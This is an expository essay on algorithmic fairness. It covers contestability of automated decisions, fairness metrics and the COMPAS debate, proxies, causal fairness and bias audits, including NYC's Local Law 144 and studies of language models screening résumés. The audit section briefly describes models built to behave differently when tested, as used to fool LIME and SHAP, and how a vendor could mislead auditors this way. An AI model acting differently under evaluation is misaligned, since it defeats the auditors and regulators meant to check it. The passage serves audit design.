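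Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, so that disagreement is resolved in the prisoner's favour. They call this a "built-in appeal", because prisoners get the benefit of a successful objection without having to make one. Compared with a single model of the same type, this method reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from 43.0% to 27.8%, but it increased the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%.

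The policy relies on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, which suits decisions about imprisonment better than decisions about lending. It can also only become more lenient as models are added, since another model can lower a person's minimum score but never raise it. A lender that approved everyone whom at least one model approved would in effect lower its threshold by an amount that depended on how many models it had trained.

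### Mistakes in the file

The second, more straightforward kind of evidence is proof that the lender relied on wrong or outdated facts. An applicant's job may have changed, her credit history may contain duplicate entries, or the lender may have attached the court record of someone with the same name. If she can prove the correct facts, and the lender's own model would approve her on those facts, then the refusal was wrong by the lender's own standard. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this on the assumption that the model makes epistemically correct decisions. A lender could deny that assumption only by casting doubt on the model it uses for everyone else.

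To make this argument, the applicant has to see her file, including what the lender collected from other sources. She also has to know whether the correction would matter. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend "what-if" access, which would let her enter a limited number of alternative facts and see the model's scores. The applicant whose ten years of credit history abroad never reached the lender could enter a long credit history and watch her score rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

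Lenders may object that such access would reveal trade secrets and cost money. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest could be meaningless without access, and that a decision-maker who can't support challenges perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. Limiting the number of queries seems a reasonable compromise, because a person checking a few errors needs far fewer queries than a competitor copying the model.

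The lender might also say there was no mistake. If "long credit history" always meant a history with domestic lenders, the file is accurate and the years abroad are a new fact that the model has learned nothing about.

### Facts the model never considered

The applicant would then need the third kind of evidence, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. It consists of facts outside the model's features that would change the decision if the lender considered them. In their example, a professor accuses a student of cheating, and the student produces early drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history. The accusation may have been reasonable given the submitted text alone, but it no longer is.

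Extra evidence can reduce the lender's errors. Suppose 100 applicants have a stable income and a short credit history, and 50 of them would repay. If the lender refuses them all, it wrongly refuses 50. Now suppose 40 of the 100 can show that they have paid their rent on time for years, and that 32 of those 40 would repay, compared with 18 of the other 60. If the lender approves the 40 and refuses the rest, it makes 8 wrong approvals and 18 wrong refusals, for a total of 26 errors instead of 50.

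Freiesleben and colleagues offer a theorem that more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions if the lender knows the true probabilities, but this is guaranteed only when the lender's threshold for approval is a 50% chance of repayment. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a group of 100 people repays 62% of the time, so the lender approves them all and makes 38 errors. New evidence divides them into halves that repay 58% and 66% of the time. The lender now refuses the first half, and its errors rise to 46. Its total cost still falls, because a 60% threshold means that a default costs one and a half times as much as a missed good loan. So there is still a case for considering all the evidence, but the guarantee is only that the lender's expected costs won't rise, and the number of people it misjudges may.

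The larger problem is that the lender usually doesn't know the probabilities. If it never recorded rent payments, it can't calculate how much they should change an applicant's score. The applicant therefore has to persuade someone, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect a negotiation. She will present only the facts that help her, so the lender has some reason to discount them. People who keep good records and argue well will also do better than equally reliable people who don't.

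Some wrong refusals will remain impossible to prove wrong. An applicant who looks like a bad risk on all available evidence, but who would have won the lottery and repaid, can't show this on the day of the decision.

### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

All three kinds of evidence concern whether a decision serves the decision-maker's own aims, and it isn't obvious that applicants are entitled to a decision that does. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that calling a decision arbitrary is best understood to mean that the selection method serves the decision-maker's own goals poorly. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is arbitrary in this sense. But an applicant who objects on that ground is telling the employer to pursue its own interests more efficiently, and Creel and Hellman don't think she has a right to that.

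They allow for exceptions. An employer may owe it to applicants to apply the criteria it has announced, and an arbitrary rule may conceal discrimination. Their argument is also about fields such as hiring and lending, where nothing prescribes the criteria. It seems much weaker for the student, because a school that punishes her for something she didn't do wrongs her, however well its software serves the school's aims.

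Creel and Hellman argue that the moral problem arises when the same arbitrary rule operates everywhere. One employer with a strange preference deprives an applicant of one job, but if most employers use the same screening software, she may be unable to find work in her field at all. The exclusion wrongs her because it would need a justification even if the rule were sensible, and an arbitrary rule provides none. Competition between software companies may not help, because models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

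This makes disagreement between models seem less of a defect. Suppose the applicant whom 65 of 100 models refuse applies to five lenders. If each lender picks one of the 100 models at random, the chance that all five refuse her is 0.65⁵, or about 12%. If they all use the same randomly picked model, the chance is 65%. If they all follow the majority, or reconcile their models until they agree on a refusal, it is close to 100%. Methods that make each lender's decisions more consistent can therefore make her less likely to find a lender that accepts her, and Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to prevent this.

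The three kinds of evidence can't support every objection. A lender could require a 95% chance of repayment and refuse applicants with a 90% chance, and those refusals would be epistemically correct. Refusals would also be epistemically correct if a model used attendance at a women's college to predict default and the prediction was accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people can contest such decisions on ethical grounds, but leave the ethical questions to others. An applicant who suspects discrimination would have to find out how the lender treats other people, which her own file doesn't show.

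## Can fairness be measured from outcomes alone?

Anyone with records of a lender's decisions and their outcomes can compare how the lender treats different groups, even if nobody can read its model. They first need a statistic that expresses equal treatment, and there are many candidates. Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* cites lists of 11, 20 and 21 of them.

### Turning equal treatment into statistics

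Much of the debate concerns models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Such a model gives each defendant a risk score S and flags those whose score exceeds a threshold as high-risk. Let G be the defendant's group, and let Y = 1 if the defendant reoffends and Y = 0 if not.

Equal selection rates, or statistical parity, require that

P(flagged | G = a) = P(flagged | G = b)

The moral idea is that groups should share a benefit or burden in proportion to their size. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this principle suitable for jobs or university places but hard to justify for predicting crime. If one group reoffends more often, even a perfect predictor violates this principle.

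Equal error rates require that

P(flagged | Y = 0, G = a) = P(flagged | Y = 0, G = b)

P(not flagged | Y = 1, G = a) = P(not flagged | Y = 1, G = b)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the model flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. Equalizing these rates across groups reflects the idea that people who behave the same way should run the same risk of a mistake. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if non-reoffenders in one group get higher scores than those in another, they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

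Calibration within groups requires that, for every score s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b)

A stricter version also requires both sides to equal s. A score should mean the same thing whoever receives it, because otherwise a judge would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently based on their group. When a tool gives only a flag instead of a score, the counterpart is predictive parity, which requires the share of flagged people who reoffend (the positive predictive value, or PPV) to be equal across groups.

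Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, doesn't use groups. It requires similar people to get similar scores:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

The scores of two people are f(x) and f(x′), d measures how different the people are for the purpose at hand, and L limits how much their scores may differ relative to d. The difficulty is choosing d. In the invented lender's table, two people with stable incomes score 0.5 and 0.9 because one has a short credit history. Whether that breaks the rule depends on the refused applicant's original question of how much difference a short history makes between two borrowers.

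### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. It compared the scores with the defendants' arrests over the following two years, counting scores of 5 or more out of 10 as high-risk. The counts come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

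| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

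ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labeled high-risk, while white reoffenders were labeled low-risk more often than Black reoffenders.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that this was the wrong comparison. A high-risk label was about equally predictive for both groups, so it met the standard of predictive parity. Other researchers found that the scores were also roughly calibrated by race. ProPublica answered that such figures might satisfy judges, the product's customers, but would look different to a defendant wrongly labelled a future criminal.

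The difference in error rates could matter a great deal to defendants. Chouldechova shows that if flagged people receive a longer sentence, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive rate serve more time on average than those in the other group, by the difference in false positive rates times the length of the extension. If every flag added a year in prison, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about 11 weeks more, on average, than their white counterparts.

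According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica kept too many reoffenders in its sample, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The extra reoffenders hardly affect the error rates, because each rate is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders. But they make a flag look more predictive in the table than it was.

### Why the measures conflict

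Both sides had their sums right. Chouldechova showed that the quantities they were citing are tied together by arithmetic.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The model flags Np(1 − FNR) of the reoffenders. Among flagged people, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV non-reoffenders for each reoffender, so the number of people wrongly flagged is Np(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the N(1 − p) people who don't reoffend gives

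FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

Suppose half the defendants in the north of a county reoffend and 30% of those in the south do. In both places the model flags 70% of reoffenders, and 70% of the people it flags reoffend. Then

North: FPR = (0.5/0.5) × (0.3/0.7) × 0.7 = 30%

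South: FPR = (0.3/0.7) × (0.3/0.7) × 0.7 = 12.9%

Counting people gives the same result. Of 1,000 northerners, 500 reoffend, and the model flags 350 of them. Those 350 are 70% of the northerners it flags, so it also wrongly flags 150 of the 500 who don't reoffend (30%). Of 1,000 southerners, 300 reoffend, and the model flags 210 of them. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 700 who don't reoffend (about 13%).

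A developer can close this gap only by creating another. Lowering the northern false positive rate to 12.9% while keeping the same PPV would make the model miss 70% of northern reoffenders instead of 30%. Raising the southern false positive rate to 30% would equalize the two rates, but the model would then flag 210 southern non-reoffenders along with the 210 reoffenders. A flagged person would have a 70% chance of reoffending in the north and a 50% chance in the south.

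The identity also shows how much of the COMPAS gap comes from base rates. If COMPAS had missed the same share of reoffenders among Black defendants as among white defendants, and its flags had been equally predictive for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been about 38%.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar theorem for scores. They ask for strict calibration in each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. Apart from special cases, no method can provide all of this. The reason is short. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Call the average score of reoffenders u and that of non-reoffenders v. Then p = pu + (1 − p)v, which rearranges to

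v = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − u)

If u and v are the same in both groups but p is not, the equation can hold for both groups only when u = 1 and v = 0, which is perfect prediction. All the conditions can therefore be met only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even coming close to meeting them requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also applies to a human judge who estimates probabilities.

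It doesn't follow that accuracy and fairness are always at odds. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole and prove that

error imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (q₁ − q₀)

Here q₁ is one group's share of all reoffenders and q₀ is its share of all non-reoffenders. The terms on the left are weighted sums of the gaps between groups. In the county, with equal numbers from north and south, the mean squared error is 0.18. The north has 62.5% of reoffenders and 41.7% of non-reoffenders, a difference of 0.208, so the total on the left is 0.18 × 0.208 = 0.0375. The unequal false positive rates account for only a third of that. The rest comes from the gap in reoffending rates among unflagged people, 30% in the north and 13% in the south, which predictive parity for flagged people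 does not cover.

A more accurate model lowers the total, and an adjustment that reduces accuracy raises it. When Elzayn and Goldin applied standard fairness tools to the COMPAS data, the tools tended to improve one measure while worsening another and raising the total. But gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the total, and its weights reflect how many people are affected, not how badly.

### Errors in the recorded outcome

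All these statistics except selection rates and individual fairness require the true outcome, which records seldom contain. ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did.

Measures of fairness based on police records can mislead when police catch reoffenders at different rates in different places. Suppose that 40% of defendants reoffend in both the north and the south, but police catch three quarters of the northern reoffenders and half of the southern ones. The recorded reoffending rates will be 30% and 20%. A score that is perfectly calibrated to those records will rate northerners as riskier on average, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. Suppose instead that a model flags 70% of actual reoffenders and 20% of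 everyone else in both places. Measured against the records, its false positive rate will be 27.1% in the north and 32.5% in the south, so it will seem biased against southerners. This difference arises because the apparent false positives include reoffenders whom the police never caught, and there are more of them in the south.

Collecting more arrest records won't reveal how policing has skewed them. Some scholars suggest predicting only arrests for violent crime, because they think policing skews those records less. A lender has a different problem, because it can check calibration among its borrowers but can't tell how many of the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

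### Why hiding race or sex fails

A simpler approach is to delete the protected trait from the data, which stops the model from using it directly, but scores can still differ by group. COMPAS doesn't ask about race, yet Chouldechova found that among people who didn't reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high. The questionnaire asks about employment, housing, and crime among friends and family, any of which can carry information about race.

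Deleting a trait such as race from the training data doesn't remove the patterns associated with it. If race helps predict the recorded outcome, features that correlate with race will help too, and a training algorithm will use them. Several weak proxies together can replace the deleted trait almost completely.

Deleting the proxies as well would require a definition of a proxy, and there are several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, by the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, begins with correlation, which leaves open how strong the correlation must be and in which direction. Nearly all graduates of a women's college are women, but most women didn't go to one. On another account, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the trait, as musical taste did in the invented hiring example. ZIP codes used by an American lender would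 not count, since they also indicate wealth. On an explanatory account, what matters is why the correlation exists, and ZIP codes are proxies because housing discrimination helped to produce it. These accounts classify the same feature differently given the same data, so the data can't show which account is right.

Hiding a trait can also make scores less fair by another measure. ProPublica found that, among people COMPAS rated high-risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. The same label therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

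### What causal definitions add

Two models can have identical error rates for different reasons. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) makes this point by comparing software that directs police using historical crime data with a system that uses video footage. Both may send more officers to minority neighbourhoods and produce more false positives there, but many people find the use of historical data more troubling. Error statistics can't account for that reaction because they don't record where the evidence came from.

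Causal definitions try to include the reasons. The best known is counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced, and which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats alongside the group measures. It requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had she belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ_{G←a} = y | X = x, G = a) = P(Ŷ_{G←b} = y | X = x, G = a)

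Ŷ is the prediction, and the arrow means setting the person's group to a or b and letting everything that depends on it change too. This is different from changing one entry in a file. Suppose the invented lender's applicant is an immigrant. Her file doesn't list national origin, but if she had been born in the country, she might have had a long credit history and scored 0.9 instead of 0.5. Her refusal would then be counterfactually unfair.

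Not everyone would accept that verdict, because it treats every effect of national origin as illegitimate. Plečko and Bareinboim, as summarised in the online reading notes *Algorithmic fairness*, therefore distinguish two cases. They associate a direct causal arrow from the trait to the decision with disparate treatment, and any path between the two, including an indirect one, with disparate impact. The lender's rule has no direct arrow, but it has a path through credit history. The diagram makes the disagreement precise, but someone still has to decide which paths are acceptable.

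Someone also has to draw the causal diagram, and outcomes alone rarely establish what causes what. Different diagrams can fit the same records and lead to different conclusions about what would have happened to the applicant.

A deeper objection is that it may not be possible to change a person's race or sex while holding the rest of the person fixed. The encyclopedia describes an argument by Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann about a model that favours mathematics graduates for programming jobs. If being steered towards mathematics is part of what being male is in our society, then the model is already responding to sex. Naftali Weinberger replies that causal tests can look at the signals of a trait, such as a name. That defence fits the experiments with paired CVs, where researchers can change only the name, but it is less help with credit histories, which nobody can reassign.

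### Which measures track unfairness

Because the measures conflict, philosophers have asked whether fairness requires all of them. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden (2021) describes a case in which nothing unfair happens and uses it to argue that calibration is the only measure that might be necessary for fairness.

Each person gets a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. The algorithm uses the label as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Room A happens to have 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. If the coins land in line with their labels, 10 of the 20 coins in each room land heads. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the positive predictive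 values are 75% and 60%.

The algorithm ignores which room people are in, and nobody could predict better, so it's hard to see whom it wrongs. Its error rates differ between the rooms only because Room B has more borderline cases. Error rates can therefore differ without unfairness, even when base rates are equal.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) describes an objection to the coin example from a paper Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò and others. They argue that each coin's label states its own chance, whereas real models base predictions about one person on how other people behaved. Fleisher answers that the labels could come from the past behaviour of other coins made in the same factory run, and the case would seem no less fair. That answer works, but Hedden acknowledges that the cases still differ, because rooms have no history of oppression and don't affect how coins land.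 Nobody can be sure that the COMPAS questionnaire covers only the right things.

Calibration also has counterexamples. Fleisher imagines a city that gives every house the top score for lead paint, because removing it is cheap and missing it could poison children. Black families' houses are more likely to contain lead, so the same score goes with a different likelihood of lead for different groups, but nobody has a complaint. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, likewise argues that in ordinary hiring we don't treat a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias. Calibration doesn't guarantee fairness either. A bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood, in order to exclude Black borrowers, can be calibrated by race if people of different races within each neighbourhood default at similar rates.

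Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, attacks the idea that calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups. Suppose 200 defendants score 0.5, with 50 in each of these categories:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 of 50 reoffend | 20 of 50 reoffend |
| Women | 20 of 50 reoffend | 30 of 50 reoffend |

The score of 0.5 is calibrated for men, women, younger people and older people, since half of those who receive it in each group reoffend. But 60% of younger men with that score reoffend, compared with 40% of younger women. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. Hu concludes that a judge can't use calibration by race to determine what a particular defendant's score means. This undermines the usual argument for calibration as a guarantee to individuals, though Black defendants would still have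 a reason to object to a score that consistently overstated their risk.

Defenders of equal error rates usually point to the harm that mistakes cause. The philosopher David Grant, for example, notes that people from disadvantaged groups often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so a poor person who will repay a loan or stay out of trouble has a harder time showing it. The false positive rate measures how often such people are wrongly flagged as high risk. But whether a high rate gives them grounds for complaint depends on what happens to people who are flagged. If a high-risk score led to free counselling instead of jail, the group with more false positives would get more help.

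Fleisher proposes treating all of these measures as defeasible evidence of unfairness, whose strength depends on background knowledge. This seems the best reading of the COMPAS figures. The gap in false positive rates is real, and anyone who thinks fairness requires equal error rates can cite it as a violation. For everyone else, it is a reason to investigate how police made the arrests, why the questionnaire covers housing and friends, and what judges do with a high score, none of which can be learned from the table of outcomes.

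Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, favours a "substantive" approach that also considers the social inequalities behind the data and how the decision affects them, instead of treating the choice between formulas as the main problem. For example, a county could leave the COMPAS scores as they are but jail fewer people before trial, which would reduce the harm of a false positive without changing any of the rates.

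## What can audits find, and what do they miss?

Tables of outcomes rarely show why groups fare differently, but an audit sometimes can, because the auditor may be able to choose which cases to test or see how the developer built the model. Each of the four main audit designs needs a different kind of access.

| Design | What the auditor needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Paired applications | a way to apply | whether changing one trait changes the decision |
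| Analysis of real decisions | records of decisions and of each person's group | whether groups fare differently in practice |
| Querying from outside | the model's scores for any record the auditor submits | how the model responds to chosen inputs |
| Inspection | the training data, the code or the model's weights (its internal numbers) | where a difference comes from and what would reduce it |

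Auditors used paired applications to study hiring before machine learning was involved. The auditor writes an application, makes a copy with a different name, sends both, and counts the pairs in which only one succeeds. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a famous example from 2004, in which economists answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

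Over many such pairs, only the name can explain a consistent gap. But the test can't detect harm from anything the two copies share. The invented lender disadvantages immigrants because they tend to have short credit histories. If an auditor sent it two copies of an application with a short credit history, one under a foreign name, it would refuse both.

An analysis of real decisions would reveal the lower approval rate for immigrants, as ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS scores revealed a racial gap in error rates, but it wouldn't show whether the lender had a good reason for its rule. Querying the model lets the auditor choose which inputs to test, but a model with many features has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. The model's answers also don't show how common each kind of applicant is, or who repays.

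### A health model that predicted the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, is the best-known audit done with access to internal data. It examined a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme offering extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. Working with a large academic hospital, the researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, the insurance data behind the scores, and the patients' medical records. They also knew what the developer had trained the model to predict.

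Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

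The model didn't use race, so changing the race on a patient's record would not have changed its prediction. Its cost predictions were also roughly calibrated across race. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. The problem was that the developer had used cost as a stand-in for need. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they faced more barriers to care and had less reason to trust doctors.

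Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illness. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. The manufacturer and the researchers then had the model predict a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%.

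The researchers discovered this without following the model's calculations. They needed to know what the model predicted and to have a record of something closer to what the programme was for. Their conclusion assumes that the sickest patients should get the extra care. A hospital that only wanted to forecast its spending could still call the model unbiased.

### Language models that read résumés

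Researchers can run paired tests on language models much faster than on employers. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, and the model answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether to offer a phone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model that Gao and colleagues tested, chose only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap in callback rates was therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The 13 later models either favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no significant racial gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while the later models either favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, or showed no significant gap between the sexes.

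Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods, which aim to make models behave acceptably, reversed the bias. That is plausible, but a single old model is weak evidence for a change between generations of models.

The average gap also understates how much names mattered. The model with the 3.01-point gap, a small Llama model from Meta, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. About 2,180 of those favoured the Black-named candidate and 1,460 the white-named one, so most of the differences cancelled out. A model could change its answer because of a name in 15% of pairs and still show no average gap, if the changes favoured each group equally often.

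In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues found a bias in favour of men in models' salary estimates. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

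Besides the name, these versions differed in pronouns, honorifics and stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Because an employer might argue that a decisive candidate is worth more, Keita and colleagues repeated the test on 300 résumés with four of the models, using the same descriptions for both sexes. The male name, honorific and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models in the recruiter role, but in only one in the expert role.

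The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, since a model could invite more women to interview and still suggest paying them less. But earlier results are also mixed. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which three models that match résumés to jobs favoured female names in only 11.1% of cases, and a 2025 study in which a GPT model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. The 2025 result agrees with Karvonen and Marks about women, but conflicts with their finding that models favoured Black candidates.

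An audit's findings also depend on which résumés it compares. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies. One Gemini model rated both the male and the female versions of an underqualified candidate's résumé significantly lower than the nameless one. Comparing only the male and female versions could have missed this effect of adding a name.

This kind of audit therefore applies only to the model, instructions and requested output it tested. An employer that changes any of these can't rely on the old result.

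### New York's experiment with compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use such software must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates the share of each race and sex group that the software selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. The result is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of software that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3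 and keep using the software without violating that law, though the employer might violate other laws against discrimination.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only software that outweighs every other criterion or overrules human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so the other employers may not have broken it. Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

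Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Withholding a poor ratio is sensible for an employer, because publishing it could help a rejected applicant sue, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day and applies only if the city notices.

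Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. (One audit can report many ratios, so this doesn't conflict with the earlier count.) Even the good ratios were often uncertain, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If x applicants are of unknown sex, the selection rate for women lies between

selected women / (known women + x) and (selected women + x) / (known women + x)

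Suppose 20 more people applied in the earlier example without stating their sex. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40/120 and their impact ratio 0.67. If it advanced all 20 women instead, the rate would be 60/120 and the ratio 1. Gerchick and colleagues applied such bounds to the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

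Some audits contained little information about the employer that published them. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same software, even though each may set its own threshold. The rules also allow test data when there are too few real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores could not show anything about the software.

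The law's choice of statistic can hide a disparity even when the data are complete. For software that gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of those are men, a woman's chance of an interview is one ninth of a man's. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, criticised this measure before the law took effect. They worked for Holistic AI, which later became one of the most common auditors under the law.

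Auditors must be independent, but employers choose and pay them. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that graded software as passing or failing, and none of its published audits recorded a failure. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients whose software failed may not have published the results.

Enforcement was weak as well. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller reviewed the responsible city agency in December 2025. The agency had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

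This record is poor evidence against compulsory audits in general, because many of the failures follow from choices that another law could avoid. For example, a legislature could require employers to file every audit in a public register and let someone other than the employer decide who is exempt.

### Whether querying a model is enough

Most employers lease their hiring software, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's code and training data. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only submit inputs and read outputs will miss too much. An auditor who has the model's weights can examine its internal signals, search more efficiently for inputs that make it fail, and retrain it slightly to bring out hidden behaviour. Access to the training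 data and the developer's documents helps the auditor decide what to test.

Some of the audits already described support this. Karvonen and Marks could edit the race signal only in models with open weights, and Obermeyer and colleagues had to know what the model they studied predicted.

A system may also behave differently under test. Slack and colleagues fooled LIME and SHAP with models that did this, and a vendor could do the same to an auditor whose queries arrive in nearly identical pairs. Tests can mislead even when the vendor is honest. Karvonen and Marks found hardly any gap between groups until they made their prompts realistic, so an auditor with the model but not the employer's instructions could easily have cleared the model.

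Cen and Alur (2024) are more favourable to querying in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They think every auditor should have at least query access, because it protects trade secrets and personal data and makes audits easier to standardise. How much more access an auditor needs depends on what the audit has to prove.

Two queries can be enough to prove that a model uses gender, but no realistic number of queries can prove that it doesn't discriminate at all. It is fair to expect more disclosure from a lender that claims its model doesn't discriminate at all.

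### Searching for a less discriminatory model

An auditor who finds a disparity may be told that reducing it would make the model less accurate. The auditor can test that claim by looking for another model with a smaller disparity and similar accuracy, since many models often predict about equally well. Suppose a lender's model predicts correctly for 80% of borrowers it wasn't trained on, and approves 60% of men and 45% of women. If another model is also correct for 80% of them but approves 58% of men and 54% of women, the lender can narrow the gap without losing accuracy. The auditor can show this without knowing how either model works.

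American disparate impact law allows this argument. Even if a firm shows that the practice causing a disparity serves a business need, the plaintiff can still win by producing a less discriminatory alternative. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) reports that some courts require the alternative to be "equally effective", while the federal employment regulator has suggested that "comparably effective" is enough. The difference could decide a case in which closing the gap lowers accuracy by half a percentage point.

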